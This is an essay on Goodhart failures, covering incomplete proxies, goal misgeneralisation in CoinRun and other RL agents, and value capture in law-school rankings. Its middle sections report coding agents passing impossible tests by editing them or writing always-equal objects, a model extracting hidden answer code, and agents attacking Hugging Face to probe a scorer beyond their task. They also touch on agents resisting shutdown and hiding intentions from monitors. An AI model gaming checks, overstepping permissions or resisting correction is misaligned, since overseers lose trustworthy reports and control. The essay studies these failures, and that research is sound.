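Neth also objects that Compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a floor. Suppose true utility can never fall below 0, and take a utility level of −1. Every feasible state is better than that, and the set of feasible states is unbounded if we ignore the lower bounds on features, since features can always fall further. Compactness therefore fails. But the machine can still go wrong in the same way when utility has a floor. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states in the same order, so the machine ends in the same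 bad corner. Unbounded utilities also cause trouble in decisions under uncertainty, which is an independent reason to want bounded ones.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Let S be the set of feasible states, s⁰ the starting state and sₖ the amount of feature k in state s.

**Minimal Balance:** for every s in S that maximises u, there is an omitted feature k with sₖ > bₖ.

Under Minimal Balance, the best feasible world contains more than the minimum of at least one feature that the proxy leaves out. Maximising the proxy drives all such features to the minimum, so it cannot lead to the best world. Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget, and finds it plausible that a good settlement would give something to those whom the proxy does not represent. Minimal Balance holds in his example, where the best state has y at 3.32. But the condition shows only that the machine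 misses the best outcome, and the machine also misses it when it starts from (2, 2), even though it helps there.

**Actual Balance** is the condition that some omitted feature k satisfies s⁰ₖ > bₖ and u(s⁰) > u(s) for every s in S with sₖ = bₖ.

Actual Balance holds when some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. The condition holds from (3, 3), which is worth 6, because the best state with y at 0 is worth 4.25. It fails from (2, 2), which is worth only 4. Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, because the best state is at least as good as the present one and so cannot have that feature at its minimum.

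These conditions also assume less about value. Compactness can hold for one utility function and fail for another that ranks all states in the same order, as the function with a floor shows. Actual Balance depends only on the order, and Neth adds that the order need not be complete.

Given the theorem, Actual Balance comes close to stating the conclusion. The hard part is showing that a real case satisfies it. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications and ends up flooding journals with variations of the same paper. A department whose papers had no significance at all would plausibly be worse than most existing departments, however many papers it published. But an agency that relieves a famine and counts only the calories it delivers may reduce the variety of the food to almost nothing and still leave people far better off than they were. Neth supports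 Actual Balance with the maxim that one should not take down a fence before learning why somebody put it up, which is more persuasive for the department than for the famine.

### Features that the goal includes at the wrong weight

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proxy can include everything that matters and still fail, because it may trade one feature for another at the wrong rate. In the paper's example, a machine runs a restaurant, and its utility function rises with both the number of meals served and the satisfaction of customers. That function can still be highest when the machine serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody.

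Their theorem concerns efficient states, in which no feature can rise unless another falls. If the set of feasible states is bounded, a proxy that rises with every feature can reduce true utility to a given level or below if and only if some efficient state has utility that low. In Neth's example, (4.25, 0) is efficient, so a proxy that includes both features could lead there.

How likely this is depends on how wrong the weights are. Suppose the machine in Neth's example maximises x + wy, where the correct value of w is 1. With w at 0.5, it ends near (3.74, 2.74), which is worth 6.47, or 97% of the best possible. With w at 0.1, the result is worth 5.05. The machine reduces y to 0, as it would if the proxy left y out, only when w is below about 0.05. In this example, at least, including a feature at roughly the right weight prevents most of the damage.

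Cross and colleagues also consider a machine whose values agree with people's about almost every state. It controls two switches at a railway junction, with four possible settings. The machine values three of them exactly as people do, but it gives the highest value to the setting that makes two trains collide. Testing randomly chosen settings would usually reveal nothing wrong, but a machine that maximises its own values will choose the collision. In a model with a continuous range of states, they prove that a proxy can be as accurate as one likes over nearly the whole range and still be highest at the worst state. These results show that such proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues say that they do not show how likely training is to produce one, and they call the proxy in their continuous proof "not particularly natural".

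Language model training provides some evidence about incomplete goals in practice. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a grader checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the model's reward depends on which ones the answer meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies 12,956 criteria written for 500 prompts. Of the criteria's total weight, 90.2% rewards an answer for containing something and only 8.6% rewards it for avoiding something. Listing the facts a good answer should include is easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble. Training on these rubrics was associated with longer answers and more incorrect claims, but the analysis does not establish that the imbalance caused them.

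*Eat Your Precision* (2026) comes close to running the goal test. It compares a model whose reward depends only on how much of the rubric an answer covers with one whose reward also depends on precision. On a scale from 1 to 7, a language model grader scored the second model's answers higher by 2.64 points for conciseness, 1.30 for relevance and 0.76 for factual correctness. Completeness was almost unchanged, at 0.05 points higher, so these gains did not reduce what the rubric already rewarded. The safety score also rose, by 1.67 points, although the training did not aim at safety. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theoretical model, a feature still left out of the proxy would end at its minimum. The method's developers ran this comparison themselves, but it suggests that some omitted features improve along with those a designer adds, which makes an incomplete goal less dangerous than the theoretical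 model implies.

### Holding things fixed and changing the proxy

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's suggestions for using a machine with an incomplete goal is to require it to leave every omitted feature unchanged. In Neth's example, the machine would then go from (3, 3) to (3.58, 3), or from (2, 2) to (4, 2), and every gain in the proxy would be a gain in true utility. This requirement is difficult to meet because the machine must avoid changing features that nobody has listed for it.

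Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy. The sensitivity of a feature is the extra true utility it brings per unit of extra cost. In the recommendation example, the scarcest features have the highest sensitivity. With revenue and quality at 2 and the others at 6, a unit of budget spent on revenue or quality adds three times as much utility as a unit spent on diversity or well-being. The designer's proxy was therefore good at first and became bad only when all four features had reached 5. If she always gives the machine a proxy made up of the most and least sensitive features, and the machine holds the rest fixed, the world converges to the best feasible state. The proof assumes Compactness, rising marginal costs, and marginal utility that does not rise.

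Without such restrictions on the machine, the person can guarantee very little. The machine might destroy much of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the safest policy is to switch it off at once. Neth adds that the method of changing proxies requires people to measure every feature and its sensitivity in every state. Anyone who could do that would know how true utility changes and would hardly need a proxy.

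### A dilemma for applied decision theory

Neth concludes that decision theory is hard to apply. It recommends maximising a utility function, which someone has to supply. A broad function, sensitive to everything that matters, could represent a person's values correctly, but nobody can write it down and calculate with it. A narrow function, such as income or citation count, is easy to use, but if Actual Balance holds, maximising it will in the long run leave the world worse than it is now.

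Neth compares this to an old dispute about induction. Rudolf Carnap had developed a formal logic of induction, and Nelson Goodman objected in 1946 that its results depended on which predicates one took as basic. Carnap agreed, and suggested that people would need a further theory of how to apply the logic. A decision theorist could similarly answer Neth that the mathematics is sound and that finding the right utility function is a task for someone else. Neth's complaint is that no available function seems suitable.

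The dilemma does not refute expected utility as a standard, since Neth uses true utility to judge (4.25, 0) worse than (3, 3). Actual Balance requires only a partial ranking of states, which is much less than the axioms of expected utility require, but the argument does not conflict with those axioms. Neth's conclusion is about decision procedures. He argues that those which maximise some measure of good consequences are often self-defeating in the long run, and he applies this to cost-benefit analysis and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He also thinks the result explains why it is often bad for people to let a simple metric replace their own values, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture.

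The standard can help to decide between finding the true utility function and using the proxy. Neth defines the ideal proxy loss as the true utility of the best feasible state minus that of the state where the proxy is highest. In his example it is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. If finding and maximising the true function would use up less than 2.4 units of utility, it is worth doing, and otherwise the proxy is better. But nobody can calculate this loss exactly without already knowing the true function.

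But a person may know something about her true utility without being able to write it down. Suppose she thinks the weight of y is equally likely to be 0 or 2. The average weight is 1, so the expected utility of a state is x + y, and maximising it leads to (3.32, 3.32). She has used neither the true function nor a proxy that ignores y. The dilemma is therefore less strict for features that people have thought of and can at least roughly measure, though it remains strict for features that have never occurred to them.

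### Why it isn't enough to obey the axioms

Some decision theorists would say that Neth has misunderstood their theory. Someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms already chooses as if maximising a utility function, so she never has to write one down and needs no proxy.

Neth replies that this gives very little guidance. Satisfying the axioms is not alone a reason to think an AI system safe, since its preferences might favour killing everyone. Asking the system to also learn human preferences does not avoid the problem, because under suitable assumptions learning an agent's preferences is equivalent to learning its utility function.

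This reply is convincing when one agent sets goals for another, but less so when someone chooses for herself among a few options. If she cares about both happiness and beauty and can compare (3, 3) with (4.25, 0) directly, she will prefer (3, 3), and no proxy will mislead her. Problems arise when there are too many options for her to compare, or when she leaves the choice to an institution or a machine that does not share her preferences. She then has to put her values into a form that somebody else can use, and the axioms do not help her do that. If she knows that the form leaves out something important and still tells the machine to maximise it without limit, the mistake is hers, not the machine's.

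### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's most practical suggestion is "chill optimization". People construct the best proxy they can and start to maximise it. If true utility starts to fall, they stop, look for a better proxy and begin again. They must be able to tell whether true utility is rising or falling, but they don't need to measure it. Researchers in reinforcement learning have proposed a similar method, called early stopping.

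From (3, 3), this method would stop the machine at (3.58, 3), just as further increases in x begin to lower true utility. If the person then made y the proxy, the machine would give up some x for y, and true utility would rise until both features were at 3.32. So in this example, two crude proxies, each used for a short time, lead to the best state. Neth does not claim that this will usually happen. The method may stop far from the best state, and a proxy that is harmful from the start will do some harm before anyone reacts.

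It also relies on people noticing the decline in time. When value depends on things that nobody can measure, people may struggle to tell whether it is rising or falling, and the effects of optimisation may be delayed. If the person in the example sees the decline only when x has reached 4.17, true utility has already dropped from its starting value of 6 to 5.17. People could also stop for the wrong reason, for example if a natural disaster made things worse while the proxy was doing good. An AI system might also not let people switch it off. Neth thinks that whether it would is uncertain, but that this is probably an easier problem than constructing the best proxy for every state.

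Neth's results describe where optimisation eventually leads, not how soon. A weak or slow optimiser may never get near the harmful region. In the example, a machine that achieved 80% of the possible increase in x would leave true utility no lower than at the start. Other forces may also prevent any process from driving a feature to its minimum, though Neth thinks it unwise to count on them. He expects the problem to be more serious for AI systems than for individual people, because developers train these systems under heavy optimisation pressure and may deploy them on a very large scale.

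## Trained systems that pursue something other than the intended goal

The machine in Neth's examples maximises exactly the function people give it, so any harm it does can be traced to that function. But developers cannot simply install a goal in a modern AI system. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a formula scores the result with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make highly rewarded behaviour more common. The trained program may pursue something other than what the reward stood for, even if the reward was right. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, as distinct from misspecification, in which the objective itself fails to capture what people want. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that one system can suffer from both.

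### The CoinRun experiment

The first experimental demonstrations came from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their main example uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. A computer generates the levels, so the agent (the program that plays) cannot succeed by memorising a route. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to a random place the agent could reach.

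The agent could still play the new levels well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The same thing happened in three other games.

| Game | Source of reward | Training | Test | Agent's behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze, first version | Cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
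| Maze, second version | Yellow diagonal line | Line anywhere | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In Keys and Chests, the agent had learned to collect keys, which are useful only as a means of opening chests. It sometimes even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying.

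An agent that ignores the coin in CoinRun will still often run into it, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) repeats the experiment. Its agent trained on 100,000 levels and then got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill in avoiding monsters and lava.

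### Was the goal wrong?

In CoinRun the reward already matched the intended goal, so the failure remains under the goal test. If "the objective" means the reward formula, this case is a counterexample to the claim that Goodhart failures always come from a wrong objective.

Defenders of that claim can reply that the training levels were part of the instructions. The designers wanted a high reward on levels of every kind, but they measured reward on levels with the coin at the end. On those levels, an agent that runs to the end earns the same reward as one that seeks the coin, so further training on them cannot distinguish the two. Langosco and colleagues point out that their agents score poorly on the reward itself, whereas a system with a misspecified reward scores highly while doing something unwanted. In CoinRun, then, the score on the training levels was the measure that stopped tracking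 the goal.

A further experiment supports this reply. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to seek it in the test. The difference in reward must have been small. Suppose an agent ignores the coin but hits it by accident in 55% of those levels, and otherwise plays perfectly. Its average reward in training is then 10 − 0.02 × 0.45 × 10 = 9.91, compared with 10 for an agent that always gets the coin.

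But if the training levels count as part of the goal, specifying a goal is much harder than writing down the right formula. The designer must also supply situations in which the goal is separated from everything that usually accompanies it. In the first maze, the researchers gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In the second maze, nothing in training indicated whether the colour or the shape mattered, and the result would have satisfied a person who meant "yellow things".

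The procedure test is less conclusive. *CoinRun* also describes an agent, trained with a different algorithm, that turned back for the coin where the standard agent stayed stuck. This agent received no reward information about the test levels, but it kept learning while playing them, so the improvement may come partly from what it saw there as well as from a better procedure.

### Did the agent have a goal of its own?

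If the agent's goal was to reach the right-hand end, it chose its means well. But it is hard to show that the agent had this goal, or any goal.

Langosco and colleagues examined the two networks used in training. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training. These estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then built levels in which the agent could walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor seeking the highest estimate would have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall in 114 trials and kept moving right in every one.

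Whether this behavior was rational depends on which network we take to represent the agent's goals. By the critic's estimates, the agent kept leaving the best place in the level. If its goal was to move right, it acted perfectly, and this is the more natural description because only the actor chooses the agent's moves during play. But the system did not contain one consistent set of goals by which to judge it.

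The same researchers also tried a statistical test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares two explanations of the path that a program takes. Let p₁ be the probability of the path if the program is pursuing some goal, averaged over the possible goals, and p₂ its probability if the program merely has fixed reactions, averaged over the possible sets of reactions. If the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the program is pursuing a goal is

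p₁ / (p₁ + p₂).

In a small grid world, this probability was 0.9999 for a program that headed for the place where the goal had been in training. It was 0.07 for a program that behaved randomly after its starting point moved. The result depends on which goals one considers possible and how likely one assumes each to be beforehand. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, and nobody could yet apply it to a language model in this form.

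### Skill makes the failure worse

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation without relying on what is inside the system. By its definition, a system misgeneralises when, in a new setting, it is still capable of what its designers intended but behaves in a way that fits some other goal, so a system that simply breaks down does not qualify. A system counts as capable of a task if a little tuning would get it to do the task well.

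In one example, an agent must visit coloured spheres in an order that it does not know at the start. During training, it shares the world with an expert that visits them in the right order, so it learns to follow the expert. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always takes a wrong order. The agent followed the bot and collected more and more negative reward, even though it could observe the reward it was getting. When they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck near the top of the map. Getting stuck hurt its score less than following the bot did, because an agent that does nothing usually scores 0 or 1.

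If the agent's goal was reward, it was irrational to keep following the bot, because it had evidence against doing so. If its goal was to follow its partner, the same behaviour was not a mistake. The behaviour fits the second goal better, though it also fits a habit with no goal behind it.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) concludes that if an agent judges its plans by a biased estimate of reward, a more accurate model of how the world works can make matters worse, because the agent will plan more competently for the wrong thing. People who blame optimisation are therefore right that better means-end reasoning is not automatically an improvement. But the planning only amplifies an error that was already in the estimate of reward.

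Another example from Shah and colleagues comes closer to showing a flaw in the learning procedure. An agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. It learns continuously, with no separate test phase. While the agent is unskilled, chopping faster always earns more reward. As it improves, it cuts down nearly every tree, and its reward stays close to zero for a long time before it learns to leave some standing. In a version where trees cannot grow back once all are gone, it never recovers. The reward formula was right throughout, but the agent became skilled enough that what it had learned earlier no longer held, as in the extremal variant. An agent that could predict the regrowth could have learned to leave trees standing without first cutting nearly all of them down.

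The same kind of failure can occur without reinforcement learning. The researchers gave the language model Gopher ten examples of a dialogue in which it asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When given 6 + 2, which contains no unknowns, it asked what 6 was. The researchers had instructed it to give the answer once it knew the values of all the variables, but every example included a question.

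### Why training does not fully satisfy its objective

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that some gap of this kind is unavoidable. It argues that the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, its term for the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its objective, is almost never exactly true. It divides the shortfall into three standard parts. If the objective is to classify images correctly, these parts can be illustrated by comparing the following error rates on the images that people will actually submit.

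| Classifier | Error rate |
|---|---|
| The best possible one | 1% |
| The best that this network could represent | 3% |
| The one that best fits the training images | 8% |
| The one that training actually finds | 9% |

The 2-point gap between the first two rows is the approximation error, which arises because the network has a limited size. The next gap, 5 points, is the estimation error, which arises because the training images are only a sample. The last gap, 1 point, is the optimisation error. Training stops before it finds the best fit, because computing power is limited or because the developers want it to stop.

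In CoinRun, estimation error caused the failure. The agent did well on its training levels, and the same kind of network learned to seek the coin when those levels were more varied. Maier and colleagues consider this type of error more serious than the others because it changes the objective that training actually optimizes, and they say it can be seen as a second source of misspecification. That view agrees with the reply that the training levels were part of the instructions.

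They also treat all three errors as zero or more, but the optimisation error can be negative. If the developers stop training early, the classifier may not yet have learned the accidental features of the training images. It might then have an error rate of 6% in use, compared with 8% for the classifier that fits those images best. The optimisation error would be −2 points and would cancel part of the estimation error. So a system can come closer to its stated objective because the developers optimised it less.

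A model can also make its own training data outdated, as a recommendation system does when it shifts its users' tastes. Maier and colleagues leave this effect out of their main argument because they consider research on it too preliminary.

Maier and colleagues go well beyond these errors to conclude that developers need to limit optimisation, because nobody can tell in advance where it starts to do harm. They argue that the model differs from its objective, that the objective differs from what people want, and that El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results show strong optimisation can turn such differences into serious harm. They add that a capable agent would find it useful to keep itself running and to resist correction, whatever its goal.

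The premise is secure but weaker than it may appear. Even a classifier that mislabels one photograph in a million violates the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, and that error rate is no cause for concern. The harm depends on how large the errors are and how they relate to the goal. Maier and colleagues accept that nobody knows this for real systems, and they describe the harmful case only as a plausible default.

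### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward changes the network during training, making certain actions more likely in certain situations, but does not specify what the network should value. On this account, people are mistaken when they say, as they often do, that the CoinRun agent failed to pursue its reward, because this assumes that getting reward was its goal.

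Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press strengthens the behaviour that led to it. The robot gets better at recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later it learns that the button causes these changes. Turner sees no reason for it to then try to seize the button, because the training has strengthened how it deals with rubbish, not any thoughts about buttons. He calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

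Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, contrary to the common objection that it eventually must. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce people who care mainly about it. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training world, training also selects for reaching red objects. CoinRun fits this account well, because during training the agent got every reward at the right-hand end of the level.

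Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms converge on the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner replies that these proofs assume far more exploration than a real agent will do. By the same reasoning, a person would have to travel across the world to take a drug if their brain would find it extremely rewarding. But people can avoid addiction by never trying the drug, and an agent that tried everything at least once would soon destroy itself.

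Turner limits his argument to training methods, such as the one used for the CoinRun agents, that adjust behaviour directly without learning a model of the world to plan with. He accepts that some people value reward for its own sake, and expects that intelligent agents may have weaker values of this kind. He also says he had not analysed language models, which learn from a great deal of text before reinforcement learning begins. In one of his examples, a person who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be becomes more inclined to act for the sake of reward. Training could similarly strengthen reasoning about tests, grades and scores in the coding agents of 2025 and 2026, because the language models behind them already have these concepts when reinforcement learning starts.

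If Turner is right, it is misleading to say that developers "give" a trained system its goal, because they give it rewards, and the goals it acquires may differ from what was rewarded. He concludes that developers should stop looking for an objective that would be safe to maximise and think instead about what kind of reasoning each reward strengthens. An accurate reward still matters on his account, because a formula that rewards bad behaviour will strengthen that behaviour.

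### Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

Coding agents are language models that write, edit and run programs. They often check their work with tests, which are short programs that compare the code's output with the expected output. Passing the tests is a proxy for doing the task. One developer complained in 2025 that his coding agent had deleted a test file instead of fixing the bug that made the tests fail.

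It can be hard to tell an honest solution from a trick with an ordinary test. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed this doubt in *ImpossibleBench* by making the tests contradict the task. In one version of each task, they changed the expected result of a single test, so that the test might require 3 where the written specification implies 2. In the other, they added a test that contradicts an existing one. They told the agents to put the specification first and not to modify the tests, so an agent that passes has disobeyed the specification, and the ideal pass rate is zero. They made 349 such tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter problems.

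GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test, but only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks. The next table gives pass rates on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests.

| Conditions | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Looser instructions | 66% | Not given | 55% |
| Strict instructions, with an option to stop and call for a human | 9% | 12% | Much smaller reduction |

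Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, counted how often the test had called it, or produced an object that compared as equal to anything. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used each of these four methods in more than 14% of their successful attempts on the contradictory tasks. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs.

The instructions in these experiments stated explicitly that the specification took priority, so the users' goal was not misspecified. If a goal was wrong, it was one the models already had. Earlier training may have instilled it by rewarding them for passing tests by any means, in which case the original fault would be a misspecified reward. *ImpossibleBench* measures how the finished models behave, so it cannot establish what their training rewarded.

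The models' behavior suggests that they did not value a pass above all else. Writing an object that is equal to everything is an effective and ingenious way to get a pass, but a system with that overriding goal should not change its behavior much when the instructions are reworded, and these models changed theirs a great deal. Under looser instructions, GPT-5 and o3 each passed more than 85% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests. The strictest instructions, which told the models to stop if they found a faulty test, reduced these rates to 1% and 33%, respectively. One of the looser versions told the models to pass all the tests, so the user had asked for two incompatible things. Another asked only for a function that met the specification, and the rates were still above 85%.

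The option to stop is even more informative, because it reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% even though an agent that uses it gives up any chance of a pass. This suggests that GPT-5 often forced a pass because it took the situation to require one, not because it preferred a pass to an honest report. However, the option came with an instruction to use it on finding an error, and that reminder may itself have lowered the rate. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

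Some of the experiments are in effect procedure tests. Letting the agents submit several times, with feedback on the failed tests, raised the average pass rate from 80% to 83% on ordinary SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on the contradictory ones. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents then did worse on ordinary tasks. When Zhong and colleagues let the agents read the tests but not change them, ordinary performance recovered, and cheating fell most for models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that had relied on editing the tests. An agent determined to maximise passes would have switched to another method whenever it could.

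More capable models generally cheated more, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cheating was also more common on tasks whose original versions were easy. So the difficulty of the work was not the main reason the models cheated, at least in these experiments.

### How cheating affects the measurement of ability

By June 2026 this behaviour was making it hard to measure what models could do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

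METR summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that this is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores the attempts in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
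|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The way evaluators score cheating can greatly change a model's measured performance. Suppose a model attempts twenty tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It completes eight honestly, cheats on eight and fails four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if the evaluators leave those attempts out. Its time horizon is below 20 hours by the first method and above 20 hours by the other two.

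None of the methods measures what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure gives the right answer only if the model would have failed all of those tasks without cheating. Leaving out the cheating attempts assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it left no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

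If a model's goal is a high score, cheating is a sensible way to save effort even on tasks it could complete, but if its goal is to do the task, cheating is a mistake about means or a failure to follow its own aim. The score is the same in both cases. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, which fits what Zhong and colleagues found.

### The motives behind the Hugging Face attack

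In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the main motive seems to have been to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete because of a mistake in the benchmark, and they were looking for a general way to get a passing score anyway.

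The agents believed the scorer would check whether they had reached the result by the intended route. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not built such a check, and the agents could have passed by cheating in a simpler way. But given their false belief, learning about the scorer was a reasonable way to get a pass. Their reasoning resembles that of a Chancellor who sets policy by £M3 because he believes it controls inflation, except that the Chancellor's final goal was good.

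The agents recognised that the attack was outside what their task allowed and joined in anyway. That counts against explaining the incident as an honest misreading of the instructions. The incident is also hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score, because some took risks with their own tasks to get information for the group. They may have expected to benefit from what the others found, or adopted the group's success as a goal.

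Evidence about motive came from the agents' messages to one another and from their chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. Such text is more direct evidence than a test score, but it may not fully explain why a model acted. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

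Chains of thought would be even less useful if developers used them as a training target. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR credits OpenAI with not training against them, because that would pressure a model to conceal its intentions. METR found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models appear to misbehave much less often, METR may become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. The rate of detected misbehaviour is itself a proxy that can fail. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

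To find out whose goal was wrong, investigators would need to know what the training rewarded. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to be able to check whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened misbehaviour. If those runs rewarded agents for passing by cheating, the developers had misspecified the reward. If the runs rewarded only honest work and the agents cheated in new situations anyway, the case would be closer to CoinRun. Researchers could also give an agent the choice in Turner's definition, between a pass without the work and the work without a pass, in many settings. An agent that consistently chose the pass, even when the instructions clearly favoured the work, would be pursuing the measure as its goal.

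## People and institutions that adopt the measure as their goal

People can also come to pursue a measure for its own sake, without a training run or a designer telling them to. The rankings of American law schools are a well-studied example. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* began publishing them annually in 1990, and the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder examined their effects in *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, draws on their findings to ask what goes wrong when someone adopts an institution's metric as a personal goal.

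### The law-school rankings

Before the rankings, law schools had different missions. Some concentrated on academic research, some on preparing students for corporate work, and others on serving their local community. Applicants learned about these differences by reading, visiting and talking to people, and in doing so, many worked out what they wanted from a legal career. The magazine then placed all the schools on one scale. A school's position depends most on the grades and admission test scores of its new students and the employment rate of its graduates.

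A law school that kept to a distinctive mission usually fell in the rankings, and its donations and student interest then dropped sharply. Espeland and Sauder report that most schools gave up their original missions and reorganised their admissions and teaching around the ranking formula. Suppose, for example, that a school admits 100 students, and ten of them scored 150 on the admission test and come from a local community with few lawyers. Replacing those ten with applicants who scored 165 would raise the school's average by 1.5 points, but the formula would not count the loss to the community.

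The Russell Sage Foundation, which published the book, says the competition made the schools' programmes more alike and less accessible to non-traditional students. According to *Law School Rankings and Federal Policies Regarding Disclosure About Affordability*, some admissions decisions make sense only as attempts to improve the figures the magazine measures.

The deans who made these changes need not have changed their own aims. If a school loses money and students when its rank falls, even a dean who still believes in the old mission has to take rank into account. Nguyen accepts that the schools' behaviour could be a response to perverse incentives, much like that of the teachers who drill pupils for an exam. A law professor who reviewed the book for the American Association of University Professors had rarely heard anyone express anything but antipathy about the rankings' validity or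 usefulness. One dean told Espeland and Sauder that the effects were "horrendous". By the end of November 2022, about twelve law schools, including Harvard, Yale and Stanford, had refused to compile data for the magazine. In *Who are law school rankings meant to help?*, Simkovic (2022) infers from their deans' statements that they hoped to make the magazine change its method. These deans evidently still judged the rankings by some other standard, although schools as famous as theirs probably risked less by protesting.

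The change seems to have gone deeper among applicants. Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions between prospective students and found that the rankings came to dominate most students' choices. Some cared about rank because employers look at it too. But most seemed to care about rank for its own sake, and assumed that the point of applying was to get into the "best" school, meaning the highest-ranked one. This evidence is not decisive, because an applicant who wants a good job may talk like one who wants the rank itself. Their choices would differ only if a lower-ranked school offered better job prospects.

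Nguyen's other example is harder to explain by incentives. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind it warned that the ranking was a gross oversimplification, but governments became very keen to move up anyway. No concrete reward depended on their rank, though they may have wanted the prestige.

### Value capture

Nguyen calls what happened to the applicants value capture. A person or group with values that are rich, subtle or still forming encounters an explicit, usually simplified expression of some value. That expression then comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life without any adjustment. In an interview quoted by Daily Nous (2026), he gives the example of people who go to school because they love education and become obsessed with their grade average.

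People can use a metric without undergoing value capture. Someone who wants to be healthier may aim for a daily number of steps because "health" is too vague to act on in a busy week. If she stops after a few months to ask whether she feels better, and is willing to drop the target if she doesn't, she is still judging the target by her richer idea of health. Likewise, an applicant who wants to work for immigration reform may consider a school's rank because a well-known school would give her influence. She can weigh that against how well the school would teach her the work.

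Capture can also be hard to detect from what people say they value. In what Nguyen calls application capture, an academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding, yet judge each of her papers by its citations and write more papers like the most cited ones.

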